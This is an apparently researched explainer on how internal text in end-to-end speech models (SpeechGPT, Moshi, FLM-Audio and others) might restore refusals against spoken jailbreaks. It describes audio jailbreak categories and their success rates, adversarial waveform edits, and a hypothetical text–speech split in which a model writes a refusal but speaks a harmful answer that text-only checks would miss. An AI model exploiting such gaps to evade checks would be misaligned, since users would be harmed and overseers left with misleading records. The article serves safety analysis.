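# Internal text in end-to-end speech models as a safeguard against spoken jailbreaks

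## How speech models came to write text, and why it might matter for safety

A voice assistant is a program that holds a spoken conversation with its user. The newest ones run on end-to-end speech models, which are single neural networks that take in audio and produce speech without relying solely on a written transcript to connect the two. Many of these models still generate internal text while producing a spoken reply. This text is made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) that may record what the user said, spell out what the model is about to say, or both.

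Internal text could matter for safety because language models learn to refuse harmful requests largely from writing, and those refusals may not carry over to spoken requests. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), and researchers know many ways to alter a spoken request so that a model answers when it should refuse. Making a model write text before it speaks might restore the refusals it learned from text. This raises the questions of whether it does so in practice, and whether an attacker can make the text and the speech differ so that, for example, the model writes a refusal but speaks the harmful answer.

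### What a transcript lets through

Older voice systems are cascades, or chains of separate parts. Speech recognition transcribes what the user said, a text model reads the transcript and writes an answer, and speech synthesis reads the answer aloud. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, trace the design back to Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, which used narrower language components where later systems used large language models. The original ChatGPT Voice also chained three models.

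The text model in a cascade receives only words. If someone says "great, another delay" in a flat voice, the transcript keeps the words but loses the tone. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, give sarcasm as a typical example of this loss, since tone can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The loss can also help safety. If there is a hum behind the voice, or a change to the waveform too small to hear, the recogniser either ignores it or transcribes a word wrongly, and the text model still receives ordinary text. Recognisers also cope fairly well with everyday noise. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, measured accuracy losses of 0.5 to 4.2 percent for a cascade that used the Whisper recogniser, against 3.9 to 12.7 percent for end-to-end models on two of the tasks.

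But the transcript filters sound and leaves meaning alone. A harmful request inside a persuasive story survives transcription word for word. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, put this into mathematics. Take the written and the spoken version of the same jailbreak, and compare the distributions of internal states that the two versions produce in a model. Suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is at most δ. Then the probability of an unsafe answer differs between the two versions by at most √(δ/2). In a cascade δ is zero, because the text model processes text either way, so a jailbreak that works in writing also works when somebody reads it out. (This assumes that the recogniser gets the words right.)

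For an end-to-end model, δ depends on how closely training has aligned the model's handling of speech with its handling of text, and once δ reaches 2 the bound no longer constrains anything. Chen and colleagues emphasize that closer alignment carries text jailbreaks over into speech. But their inequality covers any set of outputs, including refusals, so a model that treats speech much like text should inherit the text model's refusals as well as its vulnerabilities.

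### Sound as tokens, and the return of text

The case against cascades is mostly about delay, overlapping speech and recognition errors rather than safety. Défossez and colleagues point out that delays add up along the chain to several seconds, whereas people in conversation reply after about 230 milliseconds on average. A cascade also assumes that one party speaks at a time, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20 percent of spoken time. And when the recogniser makes a mistake, every later part works from it.

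End-to-end models address all of these problems at once. GPT-4o used one network for both incoming and outgoing audio, and it responded in 320 milliseconds on average, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, it still took turns, waiting for a silence before answering. Full-duplex models do not need turns because they can listen and speak at the same time. Moshi, built by the Kyutai lab, did this in 2024 with a delay of about 200 milliseconds. In July 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT Voice to a full-duplex model, GPT-Live.

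A language model can produce sound by predicting audio tokens one after another, as it predicts words. Audio tokens are discrete codes for short stretches of sound, and a decoder can turn them back into a waveform. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens, which stay close to the sounds of speech and drop much of the speaker's identity, from codec tokens, which come from audio compression and keep the voice and the acoustics. The number of tokens per second varies with the design; the model in *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 26 tokens for roughly two seconds of speech. For input, many speech models give the language model continuous features of the sound instead of tokens.

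Whatever the format, end-to-end speech models take in more than words. This is by design, but it means that an attacker's inaudible noise reaches the model by the same route as the anger in a user's voice. It also means that engineers no longer have a single place where they could read everything that passes between user and model.

Text came back for a different reason. Models trained on speech alone learn vocabulary and grammar from raw audio, but Défossez and colleagues describe their factual knowledge and reasoning as poor to nonexistent. Most speech models therefore start from a text model. Chiang and colleagues note that such a model was trained to predict words and that audio tokens are entirely new to it, so designers let it write the words first and then produce the matching sound. SpeechGPT, an early example, wrote its whole reply before speaking, while Moshi writes each word just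 ahead of its sound. Arora and colleagues mention that, besides improving answers, internal text lets developers judge the content of a reply separately from the quality of the voice. None of these reasons concerns safety, so any protection that internal text provides is a side effect.

### Refusals and the attacks on them

After a language model has learned language from large amounts of text, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. They show it such requests together with the response they want, or reward it for declining. Audio models are typically built from a text model that has already had this training, and they inherit part of its caution, according to *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

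Speech models vary in how much text safety training they inherit. For GPT-4o the loss looked small: OpenAI scored 95 percent of its answers as not unsafe when the requests came as text and 93 percent when they came as audio. Across the 12 models that Peng and colleagues tested, plain harmful requests drew a harmful answer 17.0 percent of the time in writing and 21.5 percent in speech. They also found that text safety training carried over more robustly in designs that interleave audio and text, which is weak evidence that written words help. Developers have since begun to train voice models on safety directly, as OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports for GPT-Live. This makes the evidence somewhat harder to interpret, because such a model may refuse a spoken request for reasons unrelated to any internal text.

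A jailbreak is an input that someone has crafted to get round a model's refusals. Adversarial audio is sound altered for the same purpose, sometimes so slightly that a listener would notice nothing. The usual yardstick for both is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, write it as

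(1/n) Σ E(x̃ᵢ, M(x̃ᵢ)),

where x̃ᵢ is the i-th of n requests after the attack has changed it, M(x̃ᵢ) is the model's answer, and the judge E returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, is not simply the remainder. A model can also mishear a request or wander off the subject, and then it has neither refused nor helped.

Feng and colleagues sort attacks by whether they change the wording, the manner of speaking, the waveform, or the model's internal codes. They then ran several of these attacks on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests.

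| What the attack changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain harmful speech) | 7.1% |
| Wording: the request placed in a fictional or role-play frame | 37.6% |
| Manner of speaking: accent, emotion, age, language and so on, over repeated attempts | 45.8% |
| Waveform: pitch, tempo, noise and the like, over repeated attempts | 22.3% |

A transcript would not help against the fictional frame, which is entirely in the words. The 45.8 percent also reflects more than acoustics, because the requests varied in language, which a transcript would preserve, and a request counted as a success for the attacker if any one of its recordings worked. Still, waveform edits, which leave the words unchanged, roughly tripled the success rate of plain speech, though they too were tried repeatedly. A return to text seems most likely to help against these edits. OpenAI had similarly noticed in 2024,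 though only anecdotally, that GPT-4o's safety behaviour weakened with poor recordings, background noise and echoes, and also when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking.

### Three kinds of internal text

Suppose a user asks aloud how much a 15 percent tip on a 60-dollar bill is. A model might write down the question, producing a user transcript. It might work out in text that ten percent is six dollars and half of that is three. It might also write "nine dollars" as it says so, which is reply text. Chiang and colleagues distinguish text tokens, which transcribe the spoken output, from reasoning tokens, which belong to a process the user never hears.

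| Internal text | Part of the conversation it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User transcript | The user's words | The user's tone and any other sound; the model's reply |
| Reply text | The words the model is about to speak or is speaking | The user's words; how the reply sounds |
| Unspoken reasoning | Intermediate steps between the request and the reply | Possibly the exact words of both |

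A model need not write all three. Moshi, for example, writes text for its own speech but not for the user's. Unspoken reasoning is the newest of the three, and designers have handled the delay it can cause in several ways. Chiang and colleagues' model reasons while the previous stretch of audio plays. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) describes a simpler option, in which the model stays silent until it finishes reasoning. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) proposes filling that silence with short spoken progress reports that draw on the reasoning without reading it out.

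These kinds of text probably differ in how well they restore refusals. A user transcript puts the request back into the form in which the model learned to refuse it. Reply text puts only the answer into that form. The model has already processed the request as sound before it writes its first word, so if the sound has misled it, the written reply may comply. Unspoken reasoning could help or hurt, since the model could use it to recognize that a request is harmful or to talk itself into answering.

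### Bottleneck, plan or record

How much the text helps with safety depends on what happens to it after the model writes it. In a cascade, the synthesiser works only from the text, so a written refusal cannot become spoken help. A developer can also stop the process before the text is turned into speech. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide still offers a chained pipeline alongside its newer voice models, for applications that need to store the transcript, run policy checks before the text model responds, and generate speech only after an answer is approved.

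In most end-to-end models, the internal text is more like a plan. It guides the speech, but other information also reaches the speech. Even after the model transcribes the user's words, it can keep drawing on the recording, including any adversarial noise, while it composes the reply, unless the designers remove the audio from its context. Information can also bypass the text on the output side. In what Chiang and colleagues call thinker-talker models, a thinker writes the reply and a talker turns it into audio tokens. The talker may receive the thinker's continuous internal representations along with the words or instead of them. Chiang and colleagues expect the text and speech to match closely, with slight differences. Nobody designed this channel to carry a second message, but it can carry more information than the written words, which makes possible a text–speech split, in which the reply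 text and the spoken output differ in content.

Text can also serve as a record for a separate check. OpenAI ran a moderation model over transcriptions of GPT-4o's audio inputs and outputs, and blocked the output when it found certain kinds of harm. For GPT-Live, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a server that assembles messages from partial transcripts and timing signals without delaying the audio. The newest message stays provisional, and its wording and even its speaker can change as more speech arrives. The chat window shows and updates this provisional version, while the analytics log uses the final transcript. Parts of the safety infrastructure also rely on discrete messages of this kind. Such text helps only if a check uses it to intervene, preferably before the user has heard the whole answer.

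A split between text and speech would do the most damage when the same text serves as both the plan for the speech and the record of it. If a model wrote a refusal but complied aloud, its reply text would show the refusal, and only a transcript made afterwards from the output audio would show what the user heard. Research can miss such a split too. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the judge scored the models' text responses, so a model that wrote one thing and spoke another would have passed or failed on what it wrote.

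## Models that write the whole reply before speaking

The most direct way to put text between a spoken request and a spoken answer is to finish all of the text first. SpeechGPT, an early speech model from Fudan University, transcribes the user's speech and writes its whole reply before it produces any sound. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SpeechGPT*, call this method chain-of-modality, after chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This is the end-to-end design most similar to a cascade, so if internal text restores refusals in any end-to-end model, it should do so in this one.

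### From spoken request to spoken reply

Zhang and colleagues built SpeechGPT on the text model LLaMA-13B. An encoder turns the user's speech into phonetic tokens, which the team added to the model's vocabulary so that one sequence can contain both sounds and words.

The training template for spoken conversation begins with the user's recording and a written instruction to proceed step by step. The model's output follows in three labelled parts:

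1. the user transcript, which puts the request into words
2. the reply text, which contains the whole answer
3. the reply audio, a run of audio tokens for the same answer spoken aloud

One network generates all of this as a single sequence, and each new token can depend on everything before it, including the tokens of the recording.

The team made training examples from 37,969 written exchanges with replies of fewer than 35 words, converting both the requests and the replies into speech tokens. Apart from conversion errors, the transcript in each example matched the spoken request, and the spoken reply matched the reply text. SpeechGPT learned to keep these parts in agreement by imitating the examples, but its design does not force them to agree.

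Zhang and colleagues judged SpeechGPT on selected cases and did not measure refusals. In one case, a user asks how to cheat their parents and the model advises against it, so a mild refusal can pass through the whole chain. But SpeechGPT scored poorly on later safety benchmarks.

Google's Spectron, which continues a stretch of speech rather than holding a conversation, works in much the same order. *Spoken Question Answering and Speech Continuation Using Spectrogram-Powered LLM* (Nachmani, Levkovitch and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model takes a few seconds of audio, writes a transcript, writes a continuation in text, and then generates the sound of that continuation. It predicts a spectrogram instead of using audio tokens. The spectrogram records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and a separate program turns it into a waveform.

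The quality of Spectron's speech depends heavily on the text. Nachmani and colleagues transcribed the spoken continuations and used a text model to score how predictable the wording was, with lower scores meaning more natural language. The full model scored 126, and a version trained without the text objective scored 714. The continuations also resemble the original speaker's voice, with an average similarity of 0.42, against 0.05 for SpeechGPT, which does not try to preserve the voice. A transcript does not describe the speaker's voice, so Spectron must be taking that information from the recording while it generates the sound. The information that bypasses the text in this case is harmless and even desirable.

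### The delay

These models can't start speaking until they have transcribed the user's speech and written the whole reply, so longer replies take longer to begin. Zhang and colleagues list the need to write before speaking among SpeechGPT's limitations. Nachmani and colleagues note that Spectron cannot generate its text and spectrogram in parallel, which hinders streaming.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports the wait in a later model of this kind. The time from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply was 2.95 times the length of the speech, or about six seconds after a two-second question. A comparable model that spoke without writing anything took 0.75 times the length of the speech, but its answers were much less coherent.

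The delay's one safety advantage is that a developer could check the complete written reply and cancel the speech before the user hears any of it. Neither SpeechGPT nor Spectron includes such a check.

### The two formulas

The difference from a cascade is easiest to see in probabilities. Write u for the user's audio, q for the transcript, r for the reply text and a for the reply audio. An earlier paper from the same group, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025), *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems*, sets out both designs in this form. Leaving aside the voice sample that determines how the reply sounds, a cascade computes

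p(q | u) · p(r | q) · p(a | r),

while chain-of-modality computes

p(q | u) · p(r | u, q) · p(a | u, q, r).

Each factor is the probability of one step given the terms to the right of the bar. The formula for chain-of-modality is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model that produces a transcript, a reply text and reply audio in that order. In a cascade, the reply text depends on the recording only through the transcript, and the speech depends on the recording and transcript only through the reply text. These two restrictions make the text a bottleneck. Chain-of-modality has neither restriction, so although its transcript guides the reply, the model can still use the raw audio at every later step.

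Arora and colleagues regard this as a benefit because the spoken reply can respond to the user's tone. They ranked four systems by how closely the emotion in each reply matched that of a human reply. Their model, which follows the chain-of-modality formula, had an average rank of 1.77, compared with 2.57 for the better of two cascades. Adversarial noise can affect the spoken reply by the same path as the user's tone.

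### One request through both formulas

Suppose a user asks aloud how to read a neighbour's email without permission, and suppose that the underlying text model refuses this request 99 percent of the time when it comes in writing. The user has altered the recording, but the words are still clear, so either system transcribes them correctly 98 percent of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

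In the cascade, the chance of a correct transcript followed by a spoken refusal is 0.98 × 0.99 × 1, or about 97 percent. The text model reads only the transcript, so altering the recording cannot lower the 0.99 chance that it refuses once the transcript is correct. An attacker who works only on the sound can try to lower the 0.98 by causing a wrong transcript, but this gains little because the text model then answers whatever question the transcript contains, which is probably not about the neighbour's email. The exception is a recording that transcribes as a written jailbreak, which is really an attack on the text model.

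In chain-of-modality, the refusal should arise at the same point, because the model has the correct transcript in its context when it starts to write the reply, and the request is in the form its safety training covered. But the recording is also in the context, so the chance of a written refusal may be lower than 0.99. If the alteration reduces it to 0.60 and the model speaks a refusal 95 percent of the time after writing one, the chance of a spoken refusal falls to 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 56 percent.

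| Step | Cascade | Chain-of-modality | What an altered recording could do in chain-of-modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| User transcript | p(q given u) | p(q given u) | Produce a harmless transcript, while the model goes on to answer the real request from the audio |
| Reply text | p(r given q) | p(r given u, q) | Tip the written reply towards compliance despite a correct transcript |
| Reply audio | p(a given r) | p(a given u, q, r) | Lead the model to speak a harmful answer after writing a refusal |

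If the model transcribed a harmful request as a harmless one, a developer who filtered only the transcript would miss it, but the reply text would still contain the harmful answer. If the model wrote a refusal and then complied aloud, neither the transcript nor the reply text would reveal the failure. A model with access to the recording might still recognise a harmful request that it had mistranscribed, and refuse.

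### How much the recording matters in practice

The formulas show which influences are possible, but not how strong they are. The best evidence of their strength comes from speech translation, where some models also transcribe before they translate. *Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) tests one trained model in two conditions, translating with the recording still in its context and translating from its own transcript alone. If we treat the translation as the reply text, this directly compares p(r | u, q) with p(r | q) in the same network.

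The recording made very little difference to the translation. Romero-Díaz and colleagues estimated that the speech tokens accounted for about 2 percent of the input's contribution. They also replaced part of the transcript with fluent but unrelated words. Translation quality fell at almost the same rate with or without the recording, even though the recording contained the right words.

This is encouraging for the idea that a transcript can restore refusals, because it suggests that a model mostly follows the transcript once it has one. But the average contribution of 2 percent was measured on ordinary recordings. An attacker searches for an unusual recording on which a small influence is enough, and the average does not limit the effect of such a recording.

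How much a model relies on the transcript also depends on its training data. When Romero-Díaz and colleagues corrupted the transcript in a quarter of the training examples, the contribution of the speech tokens rose to about 5 percent, and the model lost little quality even when 30 percent of the transcript's words were wrong. Recognition errors are common, so engineers have good reason to train a model this way, but in a voice assistant it would also make the model more likely to depart from a correct transcript. SpeechGPT's conversation training included almost no wrong transcripts, so the model probably follows its transcript fairly closely.

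Designers could instead delete the recording from the context once the transcript exists, so that the model writes its reply without access to the audio, as in a cascade. Doing this in the translation model did not reduce ordinary quality, with an automatic score of 87.0 without the recording and 86.7 with it. The model did lose some sensitivity to emphasis, and an assistant meant to respond to tone would lose more.

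A model can write a sentence and then fail to say it as written. Arora and colleagues had their model generate ten versions of each spoken reply and kept the one that best matched the written reply. On telephone conversations, a speech recogniser's transcript of the selected speech still differed from the written reply by around 15 percent of the words, compared with 42 percent without post-processing. Much of this difference is presumably garbled sound and recognition error rather than a change of meaning.

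### Training the transcript away

Since the transcript costs time, researchers have tried to keep its benefit without writing it. Yuen, Tse and Zhu (2024), in *Internalizing ASR with Implicit Chain of Thought for Efficient Speech-to-Speech Conversational LLM*, worked with AnyGPT, a model that can converse by the same steps as SpeechGPT. They first trained it on the full chain, using about 1,100 hours of synthetic dialogue. Then they gradually shortened the transcripts in the training examples, deleting one more token from the beginning every 500 training steps. After t steps, the number of deleted tokens was roughly

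s(t) = min(t/500 + o, K),

where K is the length of the transcript and o is a random offset. The model still had to predict the rest of the transcript, the reply text and the reply audio, so it had to manage with fewer and fewer of the user's words in writing until none remained. The hope was that it would learn to do the recognition internally.

The time to the first audio token fell 20 percent, from 1.09 to 0.87 seconds, with a modest loss of quality. Two language models compared the replies for naturalness and relevance, and they preferred the new model to the full chain in 42.3 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. The new model won 71.7 percent of comparisons against a version that Yuen and colleagues had trained without transcripts from the start, so the gradual removal evidently helped. When Yuen and colleagues also removed the reply text, the resulting model produced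 grammatical answers that had little to do with what the user had said.

After this training, the formula reduces to p(r | u) · p(a | u, r). The model no longer transcribes the request, so a developer cannot read what it took the user to have said, and the model does not have the request in writing when it composes its reply. A separate recogniser could run alongside, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4o, but its transcript would show only how the recogniser interpreted the recording, and adversarial audio may affect the two systems differently. Yuen and colleagues did not test refusals, and their quality scores cannot replace such a test, because a model could become less cautious while sounding just as natural and relevant.

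### Full transcripts in newer models

Some recent models still write the whole reply before speaking. The June 2025 model from Arora and colleagues produces a full user transcript and a full reply text before it speaks, with a delay similar to a cascade's. Arora and colleagues chose this design to make training efficient. Transcribing, answering in text and reading aloud are all close to tasks the underlying model has already learned, so 300 hours of recorded conversation were enough to teach it dialogue.

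By October 2025 the same group had moved to a streaming system, SCoT, which divides the conversation into two-second blocks and writes text for each block in turn. It can start to answer before it has a complete transcript of the request. Arora and colleagues compared versions that wrote different kinds of text:

| Text written for each block | Answer quality (language-model judge, higher is better) | Delay relative to length of user's speech |
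|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 0.29 |
| User transcript only | 2.19 | 0.56 |
| Reply text only | 3.24 | 0.56 |
| Both | 2.76 | 0.85 |

The user transcript added delay without improving the answers. Developers who optimise for speed and quality therefore have a reason to drop it, even though it would turn a spoken request into text, the form in which the model learned to refuse such requests.

The SII OpenMOSS Team (2025), in *MOSS-Speech*, also removed the reply text, arguing that text adds delay and that laughter and hesitation have no natural written form. The team reports results comparable to those of text-guided systems, but its model computes p(a | u) directly and produces no written reply in which a refusal could appear. Other designs in Arora and colleagues' survey, such as Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni, keep the reply text and generate speech alongside it after a short delay.

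## Models that write and speak at the same time: Moshi and its successors

SpeechGPT finishes its written reply before it starts speaking, whereas Moshi writes each word at about the moment it begins to say it. Défossez and colleagues call this running text an inner monologue. Most later full-duplex models keep such a text but differ in how far it runs ahead of the speech and in what it covers. Both differences matter for refusals because text can only guide speech that comes after it.

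### How Moshi produces 80 milliseconds of speech

Moshi works in 80-millisecond steps, or 12.5 steps a second. An audio codec called Mimi turns each step of sound into eight audio tokens, each with 2,048 possible values. One is a semantic token, which mainly captures the speech sounds. The other seven are acoustic tokens, which add the voice and the background.

At every step Moshi handles 17 tokens in a fixed order:

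1. one text token for its own speech
2. eight audio tokens for its own voice
3. eight audio tokens for the user's voice

In a live conversation, Moshi generates only its own nine tokens, and the user's eight come from the microphone. Moshi also learned during training to predict the user's audio, which lets it simulate both sides of a dialogue, but a live system ignores those predictions.

Two networks share the work. The large one, the Temporal Transformer, started out as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English text. It reads the tokens of all earlier steps and condenses them into a single vector. A much smaller Depth Transformer then uses this vector to produce the tokens of the current step one at a time. If V(s,k) is the k-th token of step s, and V(s) stands for all 17 tokens of that step, then

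z(s) = Temporal(V(1), …, V(s−1)),

p(V(s,k)) = Depth(z(s), V(s,1), …, V(s,k−1)) for k > 1.

The text token, k = 1, comes directly from z(s). This division keeps Moshi fast enough for conversation because the large network runs only 12.5 times a second, although each second of one speaker's audio is encoded as 100 tokens.

The formulas from chain-of-modality show what has changed. With u for the user's audio, r for the reply text and a for the reply audio, Moshi computes at each step

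p(r(s) | u, r, a before s) · p(a(s) | u, a before s, and r up to s).

Moshi has no transcript q. Its reply text still isn't a bottleneck, because every audio token also depends on z(s), which can carry information from the user's recording. The audio now influences the text too, since each text token depends on the sound Moshi has already produced. If Moshi said something different from what it had written, its next words could follow from either.

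Speech needs far fewer text tokens than audio tokens. Spoken English uses about three or four text tokens a second, while Moshi's text stream has room for 12.5. Moshi fills the gaps with two padding tokens, one for when there is no new text yet and one placed just before the next word. Padding makes up about 65 percent of the text stream in English conversation, and the whole stream is padding while Moshi is silent. Forcing the second token into the stream makes Moshi start talking immediately, so the text stream also affects when Moshi speaks.

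During training, the penalty at each step was

L = CE(text) + Σ αₖ CE(audio token k) / Σ αₖ.

CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct token, and the sums run over the 16 audio tokens. The weight αₖ is 100 for semantic tokens and 1 for acoustic ones. Dividing by the total weight makes the audio part a weighted average, so the single text token counts as much as all the audio tokens together. Each speaker has one semantic token, which makes up 100/214, or about 47 percent, of the audio part, so the text token has roughly twice the weight of Moshi's own semantic token.

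This pushes Moshi strongly toward getting its words right, but the formula has no separate term for agreement between the words and the sound. Moshi learns to match the two because the text in its training data is a transcript of the speech.

### Only Moshi's side is in writing

Moshi's inner monologue does not include a transcript of the user's speech. Défossez and colleagues left it out because they expected real-time transcription to be difficult, and because relying on a separate recogniser would contradict their end-to-end approach. Developers therefore have to infer from Moshi's reply how it understood a request.

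For refusals, this removes the more promising kind of text, because Moshi's written words begin only with the answer.

During pre-training on 7 million hours of audio, Moshi's text stream covered every speaker in a recording, and the training program shifted the text by up to 0.6 seconds ahead of or behind the audio. Later stages limited the text to one speaker and removed the shift. Because of that pre-training, Moshi may still convert a user's speech into something like text internally, even though it never outputs that text.

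### A two-second refusal

Suppose Moshi says "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in two seconds, which is 25 steps. Suppose also that its tokenizer splits the sentence into nine pieces: *Sorry*, the comma, *I*, *can*, *'t*, *help*, *you*, *with* and *that*. (The split and the timings below are invented, but they match the typical share of padding.)

| Tokens in 25 steps | Number |
|---|---|
| Text: pieces of words and punctuation | 9 |
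| Text: padding | 16 |
| Audio: Moshi's voice | 200 |
| Audio: the user's side, including silence | 200 |
| Total | 425 |

Moshi generates 225 of these tokens, and only nine of them spell out the refusal.

The timing is tight. Moshi writes the first piece of a word in the step where the word begins to sound, and the remaining pieces in the steps that follow. If "can't" begins in step 10, or 0.72 seconds into the example, Moshi writes *can* in step 10 and *'t* in step 11. It chooses the semantic token for the start of "can't" while its text still reads "Sorry, I can". This rarely matters in practice, since the two words start alike and the network has probably settled on a refusal by then. (If it hasn't, the text offers no protection at that moment either.)

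It also means a text filter would have almost no time to act. The acoustic tokens trail the semantic token by one step, so a piece of text exists about 80 milliseconds before the matching sound is complete.

### Script or transcript: the delay setting

Designers of such a model can delay either the text or the audio, and whichever comes first determines the content of the other. Défossez and colleagues showed this by training two special-purpose versions of Moshi without changing the architecture or the form of the loss. In one, the text runs two seconds ahead of the audio, so the model speaks the text it is given and works as a speech synthesiser. In the other, the audio runs two seconds ahead, so the model transcribes the recording it is given and works as a speech recogniser. The recogniser got 5.7 percent of the words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, compared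 with 3.6 percent for a dedicated recogniser with a similar delay.

In dialogue, Moshi uses no delay between text and audio. It generates the text token first within each step, so the text slightly leads the speech, but Moshi doesn't finish writing the text before it starts speaking.

| Delay | Role of the text | What a check on the text could do |
|---|---|---|
| Text two seconds ahead | Script for the speech | Stop harmful words before the user hears them |
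| None (Moshi in dialogue) | Word-by-word guide to the speech | Cut off a reply that has already started |
| Audio two seconds ahead | Transcript of the speech | Report what the user has already heard |

A mismatch between text and speech would also mean something different in each setting. If the text came first, the speech would have to depart from text the model had already written. If the audio came first, a mismatch would be a recognition error, and the text would follow the speech even if the speech were harmful. Moshi's dialogue mode lies between these cases, and its design alone doesn't determine whether the speech would follow the text or the text would follow the speech if the two conflicted.

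### Where Moshi's refusals come from

Moshi's final training stage used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. Kyutai used a fine-tuned version of Helium to write the scripts and a speech synthesiser to voice both parts. In most of these conversations, Moshi answers what the user asks. To balance this, Défossez and colleagues added questions with false premises, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Beijing, to teach Moshi to say no. They also added safety conversations, in which the user asks for something unethical or sexually explicit and Moshi refuses.

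Moshi therefore learned these refusals from spoken requests, paired with refusals in both text and sound. The speech model started from the pretrained version of Helium, which had learned from websites, encyclopedias and scientific papers but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. So the inner monologue probably had little text-trained refusal behaviour to bring back. If Moshi refuses a harmful request, it most likely learned to refuse that kind of request in speech. A model built on a text assistant that already refuses would be a better test of whether internal text carries refusals over into speech.

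Training in the same stage also varied the user's audio, changing the volume half the time, adding background noise 30 percent of the time, and sometimes adding echo and reverberation. This should help Moshi behave consistently on poor recordings, but it offers less assurance against adversarial audio.

### What the inner monologue adds

The clearest evidence that the internal text has an effect comes from comparing Moshi with and without it. Défossez and colleagues asked both versions factual questions aloud and gave Helium the same questions in writing.

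| Question set | Moshi without inner monologue | Moshi with inner monologue | Helium, in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

Adding one token per step nearly tripled accuracy on all three sets. In a separate test, models continued a three-second recording. With the inner monologue, the transcribed continuations were about three times as long and more naturally worded.

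These tests measure knowledge rather than refusal, but they support an analogy. If writing the words gives a speech model better access to facts its text model learned, it might also give access to refusals the text model learned. The analogy is weaker where the model has to understand the request, because the inner monologue contains only the model's own words. Writing those words can help it find the answer to a factual question, but to refuse, it must first recognise that the request is harmful.

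The TriviaQA results are another reason for caution, since Moshi scored less than half as high as Helium. Défossez and colleagues found that Moshi struggled with multi-sentence questions and unusual sentence structures, which its conversational training lacked. Many jailbreaks are also long and strangely phrased, so the internal text may help least with the requests that are most likely to get past the model's refusals.

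Placing text word by word doesn't always improve even ordinary conversation. In *TurnGuide*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of one 9-billion-parameter speech model on 2,000 hours of telephone calls. GPT-4o rated how meaningful the generated dialogue was on a scale from 0 to 10. A version without text scored 5.91, and a version with Moshi's word-by-word text scored 5.58. *TurnGuide*'s own method, which writes several tokens of text at once, scored 7.27. Cui and colleagues attribute the lower score of Moshi's method to the way it scatters a sentence among padding tokens. Moshi itself was trained on thousands of times more audio, which may be why it benefited from word-by-word text when the model in this smaller experiment did not.

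If that is right, the same problem could affect refusals, because a text model learns to refuse in whole sentences, and a stream that is two-thirds padding looks rather different from the text the model was trained on.

### Writing further ahead

Several newer models write in longer stretches. *FLM-Audio* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps Moshi's two-part architecture and audio codec, but writes each sentence without gaps. The speech starts up to two tokens after the text. The model writes 12.5 tokens a second and speech needs only three or four, so the text soon gets ahead of the speech, and the model fills the remaining time with waiting tokens. It would finish writing the nine-piece refusal after 0.72 seconds, with more than 1.4 seconds of speech still to come.

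FLM-Audio's text covers only its own reply, but in an intermediate stage of training the model also transcribed the user's whole request before writing an answer. In the final stage, Yao and colleagues deleted the transcript from the examples, so the model had to infer the user's intent from the audio. This brought its response time down to Moshi's. Yuen and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they gradually removed the transcript from AnyGPT.

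*CharDuplex* (2026) describes a model that also writes its reply in one run at the start of its turn and then emits padding until the speech ends. If the user interrupts, it abandons the remaining text and speech.

TurnGuide and BayLing-Duplex alternate short blocks of text and sound in a single sequence. In TurnGuide, up to five text tokens come just before a 0.4-second chunk of the model's speech. Each BayLing-Duplex block covers 0.8 seconds and contains ten tokens of the user's speech, then five text tokens, then ten tokens of the model's speech (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026). The user never sees or hears the text, but the model's speech tokens in the block depend on it. In dialogue, both models write text only for their own speech.

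These differences matter in the example, even though they look small. The table is for a case where "can't" begins 0.64 seconds after the speech starts and the reply starts at the beginning of a block.

| Design | Written before the first sound | When "can't" is complete in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | "Sorry" | 0.08 seconds after the word begins to sound |
| FLM-Audio, with a two-token lead | "Sorry," | 0.48 seconds before the word begins to sound |
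| TurnGuide and BayLing-Duplex | "Sorry, I can't" | Before the reply begins to sound |
| Chain-of-modality | The whole sentence | Before the reply begins to sound |

With blocks of five tokens, the model commits to a refusal in its text before it speaks. For a short refusal, this gives most of the benefit of chain-of-modality with a fraction of the delay. The benefit is smaller for a long answer that begins harmlessly and turns harmful later, because the model hasn't written the later part when it starts speaking.

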